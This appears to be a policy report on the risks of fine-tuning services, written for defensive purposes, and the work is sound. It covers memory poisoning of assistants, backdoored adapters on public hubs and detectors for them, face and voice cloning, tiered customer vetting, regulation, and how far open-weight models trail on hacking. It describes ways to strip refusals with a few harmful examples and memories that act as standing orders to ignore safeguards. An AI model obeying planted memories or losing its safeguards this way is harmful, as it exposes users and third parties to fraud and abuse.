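It is less clear whether flattery comes from knowing the particular user or from having any profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sets up a test by giving a model the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of a very different person. If a stranger's profile increased agreement as much as the user's own, making profiles more accurate would not reduce the flattery.

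*OP-Bench* (2026) measures whether an assistant agrees with false facts, exaggerated value claims, and memories that don't exist. The last matters for security because an assistant that confirms an invented memory could also accept a false claim that its user once approved a payment.

There is much less evidence about refusals. Memory doesn't alter the weights, so it can't weaken refusals the way fine-tuning does, and deleting the saved text should restore the model's earlier behaviour. But saved text can still act as a standing instruction to ignore a safeguard, as OpenAI's 27 summaries suggest. A provider could check for this by running its usual tests with harmful requests on accounts with months of realistic history as well as on empty ones.

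OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a new section on using memories and past conversations. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document.

### Adapters from public hubs

Adapters are small enough to share easily, and hobbyists and companies download them from public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. As Li and colleagues describe, an attacker can publish a useful adapter with a backdoor and wait for people to install it, without needing access to anyone's training job. A firm that downloads such an adapter for summarising contracts may test it on contracts, find that it works well, and never discover the backdoor.

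A downloaded model file can be dangerous because some older file formats can contain program code that runs when the user opens the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code of this kind. Virus scanners can find much of it, and the newer safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and their labels.

Even a file that contains only numbers can hold a backdoor, and a virus scanner cannot detect whether a set of weights makes a model give deceptive answers. Finding this out requires testing the model's behaviour or using a tool that looks for patterns in the weights. Sun and colleagues built such a tool, PEFTGuard (2024), and tested it on 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters. It was almost perfectly accurate in most tests.

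That result may not hold for adapters from strangers, because the researchers made the backdoored examples with known methods. Other reasons for caution are that Bao and colleagues got poor results with an existing adapter detector and that Safe LoRA failed to remove a backdoor from a shared adapter.

People often combine adapters, for example one for a drawing style and another for a character. The combined weights are:

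W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths the user chooses. A site can scan each adapter separately, but the user runs their weighted sum, at strengths the site may never have tested. With 10,000 adapters for the same base model there are almost 50 million pairs, so no site could test them all. A company can test the combination it intends to use, download from a publisher it knows, and keep that version instead of updating automatically.

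### Copying a face or a voice

An image model can learn to imitate someone from a few pictures because its original training already covered skin, hair, lighting and expressions. The new training only has to add what distinguishes that person. Ruiz and colleagues showed in *DreamBooth* (2022) that three to five pictures of a subject could be enough. Some later tools need a single photograph and no new training, because a separate network turns the face into numbers that guide the image model.

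Voice cloning works in a similar way. Microsoft trained its VALL-E model on 60,000 hours of speech from thousands of people. The model could then read a written sentence aloud in the voice from a three-second recording. In 2024 OpenAI said its Voice Engine needed 15 seconds. Most people who have left a voicemail greeting or posted a holiday video have already provided enough speech for cloning.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford searched model descriptions on Hugging Face and Civitai and found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people. Most of these models were on Civitai, and many were LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022.

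Women were the targets of 96% of these models, and many descriptions suggested that the models were meant for making sexual images. The targets included celebrities but also Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making such an adapter took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The count leaves out private files and public ones without recognisable descriptions. Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims or images, since one person may download a file several times and never use it.

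Both sites' rules already prohibited these models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and citing new laws, Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. A ban on one large site makes the files harder to find, but it can't remove the copies people already have.

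Lawmakers focused on the images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave websites until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK passed a law in 2025 against creating such images of adults or asking someone else to create them. Neither offence targets someone who only shares an adapter, even though one adapter can produce thousands of images. The UK government separately proposed an offence covering AI models designed to make images of child abuse.

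### Proof of consent for voices

Companies that host voice cloning can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six of them by trying to clone a voice from a public recording without the speaker's involvement.

| Company | What it required before cloning a voice |
|---|---|
| Descript | A recording of the speaker reading a consent statement |
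| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live for a customer's first clone |
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | The customer's own assurance of having the right to clone the voice |

The last four had no technical barrier, so a fraudster needed only to tick a box. The other two made misuse harder, although Consumer Reports found that a determined person could get around their checks. Google and Microsoft's cloud services were stricter, requiring a recorded consent statement and limiting access to approved customers. OpenAI limited Voice Engine to a small group of partners, who had to agree to obtain the speaker's explicit consent.

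A good consent check has the speaker read a new, randomly chosen sentence, then compares that recording with the voice sample to be cloned. This stops someone who has only old recordings. It is less effective against someone who can imitate the voice with another tool, so the provider should also record who made each clone and remove the clone if the speaker objects. The check takes an honest customer about a minute, so it is hard to justify leaving it out.

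Consent checks work better for voices than for faces. A voice service usually creates one saved profile per speaker and can ask for consent at that point. An image service may receive a photograph of five people from a customer who only wants to brighten the sky.

### Which controls carry over from fine-tuning

Shared adapters for language models are the closest to fine-tuning, because somebody else trained them. A hub or a cautious company can compare the model with and without the adapter, give both versions the same harmful requests, and examine the change in the weights. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent got its best clues from the training data, but a hub usually lacks that data. Hubs could encourage publishers to supply it, and could mark the adapters that come with it.

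Memory attacks resemble poisoning a customer's training data, since in both an outsider hides text in material that an honest person supplies. The remedies differ because memory is separate from the model. A provider can delete a false memory in seconds, whereas removing a bad example's influence from trained weights is difficult. But memory can change every day, so a single audit before release is of little use. Providers need to control what enters memory and require approval for consequential actions.

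Cloned faces and voices need controls that fine-tuning services don't normally have. Testing whether the model still refuses dangerous requests won't protect someone whose face an adapter can reproduce, and vetting the customer helps only if the customer is the one likely to lie. The person at risk is usually not a customer, so the service needs to ask their permission before making the clone and give them a quick way to have it removed.

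## How providers could restrict access, and what that would cost

Providers can't yet catch every harmful training job or make training itself safe, so they may also want to control who can train which models. Restricting access works best against people who would otherwise keep trying from new accounts. It does little about careless customers or poisoned data. The burden falls mostly on small firms and independent researchers.

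There is little direct evidence of how many attackers such restrictions stop. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, lists access control among five current practices against the worst misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The other four are filtering pretraining data, safety training, monitoring, and evaluations before release. GovAI sees the evaluations as a guide to release conditions, so a developer would measure what a model can do before deciding how strictly to vet its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on safeguards in real use is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. By mid-2025 some developers had begun to estimate the risk that remains when several safeguards work together, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry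 body. For now, the case for each control is based mainly on how it works and on a few programmes that already use it.

### Checking who the customer is

An identity check ties an account to a person or a registered organisation. In April 2025 OpenAI announced one for organisations that wanted its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organisation. But the check verified organisations, not individual users, as the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025). A hospital could pass it once, and the provider still wouldn't know which of several thousand employees had uploaded a training file.

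Identity checks are most useful alongside detection. Suppose every harmful job is equally hard to spot, and the provider bans the customer whenever it catches one. The average number of accounts an attacker needs, n, then depends on the detection rate, d:

n = 1 / (1 − d)

At the auditing agent's headline detection rate of 56.2%, an attacker would need about 2.3 accounts on average. Anyone can open two or three email accounts in minutes, but finding two or three people willing to show a passport is much harder. At 90% detection, the attacker would need ten accounts. With no detection, one is enough, and an identity check deters only people who are afraid of being traced later.

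The case for identity checks is strongest where a provider can't judge the content itself. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes this argument about AI tools that design proteins. Nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so filters that look for known threats miss new ones. The paper proposes three tiers of customer checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Fine-tuning data poses a similar problem, because individually harmless examples can together teach a model something harmful.

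Checking account history is cheaper and requires no documents. A provider could allow training only after several months of ordinary paid use. This would stop throwaway accounts, but an attacker could open several in advance or take over an old one, and every new business would have to wait. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes safeguards for approved security work, has a similar test. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year to qualify for the programme's middle tier.

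With an approval list, the provider decides whether to give each customer access. Google uses one, the Fairwind Program, for versions of Gemini with looser cybersecurity limits. It has dropped the approval requirement for AlphaGenome, a model for analysing DNA. According to Google Cloud, any of its customers has been able to run the model without asking for access since 17 November 2026. An approval list keeps out strangers, but an approved customer can still be careless, change its plans or lose control of its passwords, so approvals need regular review.

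Approval can also confuse honest customers. Dev_Team1, the developer who asked to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could use the model but couldn't find it in the list of tunable models. The developer had prepared the training data and assumed that Google had to approve the project. Google suggested contacting a sales representative or trying another forum, but didn't confirm that an approval list existed. When Google Cloud announced a preview covering this model and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it listed the permitted regions but no approval step, so it's unclear whether the preview was open only to approved customers.

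### Limiting what customers can train

A provider could offer new customers only supervised fine-tuning. This would rule out preference tuning, which can weaken refusals more, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which is harder to inspect. But it wouldn't stop the simplest attack, which is supervised fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples.

A cap on the amount of data would miss the same attack. It would be more useful against a customer trying to restore dangerous knowledge that the developer had filtered out before pretraining, since that takes a lot of specialist text. The cap would have to apply to the total across all linked jobs. It would also leave honest customers with large archives with worse models.

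The provider can also limit the measurements it returns. Google Cloud says its customers can watch training metrics on a monitoring page. These metrics help an honest customer notice when a model starts to memorise its examples, but detailed measurements can also help an attacker. A provider could round the figures or update them less often for customers it doesn't know. After safety tests, it could tell a verified hospital which categories its model failed, but tell an unknown account only that its model failed.

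Offering only less capable models for fine-tuning limits the damage if every other control fails. FAR.AI recommends this approach, which applies equally whether a customer is malicious, careless or using poisoned data. But a small model may still be good enough for fraud or harassment. Small size also becomes a weaker safeguard as models improve, because a new small model can be more capable than an old flagship. A provider would need to base the limit on measured abilities and test each new model against it, even if the model replaces one that customers could already tune.

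Closed models normally stay behind the provider's filters after tuning, so the provider mainly has to decide who can loosen those filters. Wybitul (2025) proposes sorting each generated answer into a risk category, then checking whether the user has the verification required for that category. A hospital pharmacist could then get an answer about lethal doses but not malware. This is more precise than giving a user one trusted status for everything. But like other filters that judge each answer separately, it can miss a harmful request that has been split into harmless-looking parts.

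Restrictions on fine-tuning also don't stop people from using a model's answers to train another model. OpenAI prohibits this when the new model is meant as a substitute for its own. According to the OpenAI policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, such training can transfer abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI can close an account for breaking this rule, but only if it notices the copying.

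### Logs, suspensions and shared reports

Logs let a provider connect a harmful conversation to a training job and an account, and suspending the account stops further use. Neither can undo harm already done. Suspension also affects everyone who shares the account, sometimes thousands of people. If one hospital employee misuses a tuned model, suspending the hospital's account would take the model away from everyone who uses it there.

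Google introduced a partial remedy on 11 November 2026. Companies that serve many users can now attach an anonymised user identifier to each request, so that Google Cloud can trace a violation to one person and is less likely to penalise the whole project. The remedy works only if companies supply the identifiers.

Resellers create another gap, because someone the provider has refused could buy access from someone it has accepted. OpenAI now requires businesses to get approval before giving others direct access to its models. An ordinary app that uses a model for one of its features doesn't need this approval.

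A banned customer can also go to another company. Providers could stop some of this by sharing confirmed cases of abuse. They might exchange identifiers of fraudulent accounts or digital fingerprints of harmful training files, without passing on the files. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a May 2026 brief on information sharing and incident reporting, so the industry has at least begun to discuss the subject.

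A false report could shut an innocent business out of several services at once. Because the auditing agent raises false alarms, providers should share only cases that a person has confirmed, and should let customers see and challenge the report. A provider that withdraws a report should also tell the others.

### What cybersecurity customers already go through

The most detailed precedents come from cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals need many of the same abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving its strongest model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. By August it planned to widen its verification programme, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. The waiting times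 in the table are Anthropic's targets.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it supports | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
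| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Not given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised tests and vulnerability research | Not given |

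These programmes relax safeguards without removing them. Approved customers may still have requests refused, and both companies' general rules still apply. The programmes don't cover training, but a fine-tuning service could ask for similar evidence.

Applicants for Anthropic's middle tier must attest to phishing-resistant sign-in methods, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. An established testing firm also needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a year-old registration, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

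Anthropic also distinguishes between a customer's own work and work for others. A security firm that uses Claude for its clients needs separate approval for each service, which is meant to take about a week. Its staff must operate the model and review the results before clients see them. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let the firm's customers write their own prompts. The same distinction would make sense for fine-tuning, since a tuned model that twenty hospital staff use is easier to supervise than one on a public website.

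OpenAI says individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be adults with a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. They must also pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In July the deadline for existing members to meet the security requirements was 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's later instructions give 1 October. The key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't help OpenAI judge the owner's intentions.

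OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it uses them together with its other safeguards.

Vetting also goes wrong for honest users. OpenAI had to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but the users had to apply again under the current rules with no guarantee of success. When an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. People in some regions can't join. A fine-tuning service that copied these rules could leave a business without a working product because of someone else's mistake. It would need a proper appeals process and a period in which existing models kept running.

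### When the US government chose the customers

In June 2026 the government took over some decisions about access from companies. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, about 20 at first (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Two weeks earlier Anthropic had taken two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. The government then allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, remained unavailable.

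OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were "deciding company by company who gets access" without a law, a process or oversight. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. He works for an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but others can test his objection against evidence.

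The restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol were temporary, and by December OpenAI listed it among the models available with standard safeguards to users outside Daybreak. A short approval-only period therefore seems a practical way to learn about a new model, though this doesn't show that the vetting prevented any attacks. The complaints are a good reason to publish the conditions for fine-tuning access before customers apply, whoever makes the decision.

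### How tiers could work for a hospital

Imagine a hospital that wants three tuned models. The first would turn doctors' notes into discharge letters, using 40,000 old letters as examples. The second would help its poisons unit with questions about overdoses that the base model often refuses. The third would help a laboratory study dangerous infections. A provider could handle them like this:

| Tier | What the hospital provides | What it can train | What the provider does |
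|---|---|---|---|
| Open | An account and a means of payment | Small models, with supervised fine-tuning | Adds safety examples, audits each job, keeps filters fixed |
| Verified | Registration documents, a responsible manager, secure sign-in | Larger models, with preference tuning as well | Audits each job, explains failures, allows changes to medical filters |
| Approved project | A description of the work, named staff, evidence of supervision | The most capable tunable models, with fewer refusals in one field | Repeats audits, reviews logs, checks again when the work changes |

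The discharge letters need only the open tier, so the hospital could start on the day it opened an account. The poisons unit needs the verified tier because its model must answer questions that would be worrying if a stranger asked them. The provider would confirm that the hospital exists and has such a unit, then relax the medical filters and leave the malware and fraud filters unchanged.

The laboratory would need approval for its specific project. A good reviewer might find that the laboratory only needs help with patient records and could use a lower tier. If it did need help with detailed biology, the provider would limit access to named staff and require a new application for any other use. FAR.AI would still object if the model would be too dangerous without its refusals, because a trusted employee can turn malicious and an outsider can steal an account.

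Every tier includes an audit because a customer's good reputation doesn't make its training file safe. If somebody had planted examples in the old discharge letters, the hospital would unknowingly upload them. If vetting works, harmful jobs become rarer, so a larger share of the audit's alarms will be false. Reviewers would have to keep taking each one seriously even if most were false.

### What law and official guidance require

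Under the EU AI Act, a customer who modifies a general-purpose AI model can become a provider in the legal sense, with duties such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The duties cover only the modification.

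If a customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵ calculations when the original model poses systemic risk (the Act's category for the most powerful models) and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

A common estimate of training compute, C, is:

C = 6ND

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. If the hospital's 40,000 letters average 1,000 tokens and the model trains on them three times, D is 120 million. For an imagined model with 100 billion weights, C is about 7.2 × 10¹⁹. A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly 46,000 times C. The hospital would therefore not become the model's provider.

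The threshold is a sensible way to spare small customers paperwork, but it's a poor measure of danger because fine-tuning on ten examples, which takes very little computing, can remove a model's refusals. The Commission's underlying concern is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator might be able to consider more than the threshold. Still, a provider can't assume that responsibility for a tuned model has passed to the customer.

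The hospital could also take on duties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to decide how urgently emergency patients need care. If the hospital turned a general model into such a system, it could become its provider regardless of how much training it did.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with fine-tuning more directly. Under its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, signatories commit to safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Tamper-resistant training has mostly failed under continued attack, so a signatory that sold fine-tuning for such a model would struggle to meet this standard with trained refusals alone. It would need audits, filters or vetting too. The code also suggests staged access, such as starting with vetted users.

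NIST, the US standards agency, has published voluntary draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. It recommends that developers consider how attackers could get around safeguards and how the method of release affects the risk. A developer that sold fine-tuning and followed the guidance would have to include fine-tuning among the possible attacks. The guidance doesn't require developers to vet their customers.

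California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes a developer's own later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing its training into stages. The hospital's fine-tuning job would add almost nothing to the total.

Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI in late 2026, including one from Trahan, but none had become law by early December. The bills focus on the most advanced models and their developers. Their effect on fine-tuning services would depend on whether a tuned version counts as a new model and whether government evaluators would test a model with its fine-tuning service switched on. Requiring such tests would be more practical than treating each tuned version as a new model, because regulators could assess one service, including its audits and filters, while approving every customer's model separately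 would be unmanageable.

### Privacy, small firms and customers who leave

Vetting requires a provider to collect identity documents, and monitoring requires it to keep conversations, which may contain patients' records if the customer is a hospital. Anthropic normally requires data retention in its cybersecurity programme, which supports techtipsy's complaint about losing an exemption. But an organisation that already has an exemption for certain powerful Claude models can keep it throughout the programme for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

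OpenAI treats data retention and trusted access as separate decisions. A project with an agreement not to retain data can use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model if it sets up Private Safety Processing. This arrangement suggests that monitoring doesn't always require giving up strict data controls, though a small clinic may lack the staff to set it up. A fine-tuning service could also limit the data it retains by auditing a job, keeping the risk score and the reasons for it, and deleting the training file.

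Vetting is harder for small firms because the paperwork is about the same whatever a firm's size. A large hospital has a legal department and a security team, while a two-person start-up may have neither and may have registered too recently to qualify. Accepting alternative evidence from small testing firms, as Anthropic does, is a helpful idea, but a firm that can't meet all four conditions can't enter the middle tier. Individuals can't normally get Daybreak Red, which is required for fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest generally available model.

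Providers could make the approval process fairer by accepting a reference from a university or professional body, and by letting applicants start in a lower tier while they wait, as Anthropic does. Publishing approval rates by company size and country would show whether the rules excluded honest customers more often than intended.

Some customers will leave if they can't tune a suitable model. In early 2026, a business that edited Korean-language documents was using a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. The old model was due to shut down on 17 June, and no newer Gemini model could yet be tuned, according to *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a question on Google's developer forum. The business wrote in *Request*, a thread started by Ollar, that it expected a "painful process" of moving to other platforms. Ollar's start-up had tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify personalities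 and also wanted a successor.

Google later made several Flash models tunable, but not a successor to the larger Pro model. It gave no safety reason for the gap, so these complaints aren't evidence against safety rules. They show that a customer who has built a product on a tuned model can't easily wait for a replacement. A provider that tightens access should give notice and keep old tuned models running for a time, unless a particular model is dangerous.

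Restrictions may also give an advantage to companies that do less checking. Honest customers who leave a careful provider may move to a service with weaker audits or to an open-weight model. Common minimum rules for hosted services would reduce that advantage. They could also make it harder for new companies to enter the market, particularly if the rules required a large compliance team instead of a result, such as passing an independent test.

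### Keeping the service open to researchers

The loss to research is easy to underestimate because nobody can list the discoveries that restrictions would prevent. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service. They weren't trying to remove refusals, and a reviewer who asked for a precise description of the expected harm might have denied them access. Several other studies described earlier also relied on hosted fine-tuning.

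Researchers can do much of this work on open-weight models, and several teams have reproduced emergent misalignment in them. But only people with access to the services can test whether OpenAI's data check works or whether Google's filters catch a tuned model's answers. If a provider admits only customers it has chosen and forbids testing without permission, outsiders have to rely on the provider's own account of its safeguards.

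OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers subsidised use of its models. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* lists alignment among the subjects it particularly wants researchers to study, and mentions fine-tuning as one possible method. But OpenAI's fine-tuning platform is closed to new users, so unless OpenAI makes exceptions, a researcher new to the platform could get subsidised use of the models but could not fine-tune them there.

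Bucknall and Trager's proposal for controlled access could allow this work to continue. A researcher could train a powerful model inside an isolated project with a spending limit and no public endpoint. Since the purpose is to study failures, the provider could let training continue after an audit flagged it, but would prevent the model from leaving the project. The researcher would get enough measurements to explain a result without needing to download the weights.

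The terms of researchers' access matter as much as the technology. If a provider can reject any project that might embarrass it, research will concentrate on problems the provider already admits. An outside panel could choose projects and hear appeals, while the provider kept the power to stop an immediate danger. Researchers would also need a written promise that good-faith tests within the agreed limits wouldn't lead to suspension or legal action. They could report serious flaws privately first, then be free to publish after a fixed date.

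Graduate students and small research groups also need a quick way to get access. A university could vouch for them, and those without one could start on a small model and move to stronger ones as they completed projects safely. Providers could reserve a small number of places for exploratory work that doesn't begin with a prediction.

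## Do limits on closed models matter when open-weight models can be retrained?

Limits on closed models matter most when a closed model can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can yet. For part of 2026 that was true of some advanced hacking skills. But the closed models that customers could fine-tune in December 2026 were mostly small or old, and a skilled attacker could probably have used the best open-weight models instead.

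Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made the sceptics' case about cybersecurity. Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to selected defenders. Uren thought that by June open-weight models had come so close to the best closed ones that nobody could restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning people. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

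### When a substitute defeats a restriction

A restriction prevents harm only if the attacker can't get similar help elsewhere at a similar cost. Suppose a provider shuts would-be attackers out of a closed service. The number of successful attacks it prevents per attacker, D, is:

D = q − (1 − g)r

Here q is the chance that an attacker would succeed with the closed service, g is the share of attackers who give up when they lose access, and r is the chance of success for those who switch to the next best option. With hypothetical values of 0.30 for q, 0.4 for g and 0.20 for r, D is 0.18, or 18 fewer successful attacks per 100 attackers. The sceptics in effect assume that hardly anyone gives up and that the substitute works just as well, which makes D roughly zero.

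D can also be negative. If a closed service already catches most attackers, q is small, and turning them away sends them to open-weight models that nobody monitors. With q = 0.10, g = 0.20 and r = 0.20, the restriction causes six extra successes per 100 attackers. Nobody seems to have measured g or r for fine-tuning, so the argument must rest on indirect evidence about how good the substitutes are and how hard they are to use.

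### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are about three months behind publicly available closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that scores models from different years on one scale, and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

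The gap in cybersecurity looks about twice as long as Raschka's figure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the top open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The comparison with Raschka's figure is a little unfair because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights weren't out yet. But on its general index, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, which still suggests a longer delay for hacking than for general ability.

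The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models directly, using 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on one network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the gap had broadly held since the summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest network.

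### Why a general score can mislead

Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July. That would suggest an attacker had to wait only three months for equivalent help. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger difference in the skills that matter most to an intruder. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI.)

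| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on building attacks from 41 known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws from which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though the best models did so more often. In the browser test, it never gained full control, while the closed models succeeded about half the time. Describing a model as months behind can therefore obscure the fact that it lacks a dangerous ability entirely.

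The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. An American official had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned general knowledge and programming from those answers, but little about attacks. The accusation is unproven, but if the explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones.

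A general score can also overstate how far a model lags in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall ability to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its hacking ability to that of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking.

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months where the questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores probably overstate what open-weight models can do.

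The two institutes also switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so an attacker who can't get past them may already get more help from Kimi K3. The gap in ability between the American models and Kimi K3 is a fair measure of what someone would gain by removing the safeguards from a top closed model, and a badly guarded fine-tuning service is one way to remove them.

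However, companies rarely sell fine-tuning for their top models. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers, but CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5. The only Gemini 3 models Google lets customers tune are from its cheaper Flash line. An attacker choosing a model to retrain today would probably find a stronger open-weight one. This makes the substitution argument more persuasive for fine-tuning than for access to closed models in general.

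Almost all of this evidence concerns hacking, and AISI warns against using it to draw conclusions about other abilities. The estimate for biology is vaguer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

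### Three routes for an attacker

An attacker who wants a retrained model can use a closed provider's fine-tuning service, pay a company to retrain an open-weight model, or retrain one on their own or rented machines.

| | Closed model's service | Host for open-weight models | Own or rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under $1 for a tiny job, about $120 for the average job in the auditing study | Charges for computing time, with no hardware to buy | Free weights; a home computer for small models, many data-centre chips for the largest |
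| Skill | Preparing a file and getting it past the checks | Some programming, with recipes to copy | Running the software and hardware, or downloading a model that somebody else has altered |
| Traceability | The provider has the account, the payment, the training data and the conversations | The host has the account, the payment and the training data | Nobody sees the data; a rental company has the payment details |
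| Power to cut off access | The provider can withdraw the tuned model | The host can close the account, but any copy the customer has taken away still works | A rental company can take back its machines, but nobody can recall the model |

AISI compared models at their makers' advertised prices and found that closed models cost more to use than open-weight ones. One long attack run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack, so its run was less useful. On short tasks that both models always solved, the average cost was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can accept a weaker model could therefore make many more attempts for the same money.

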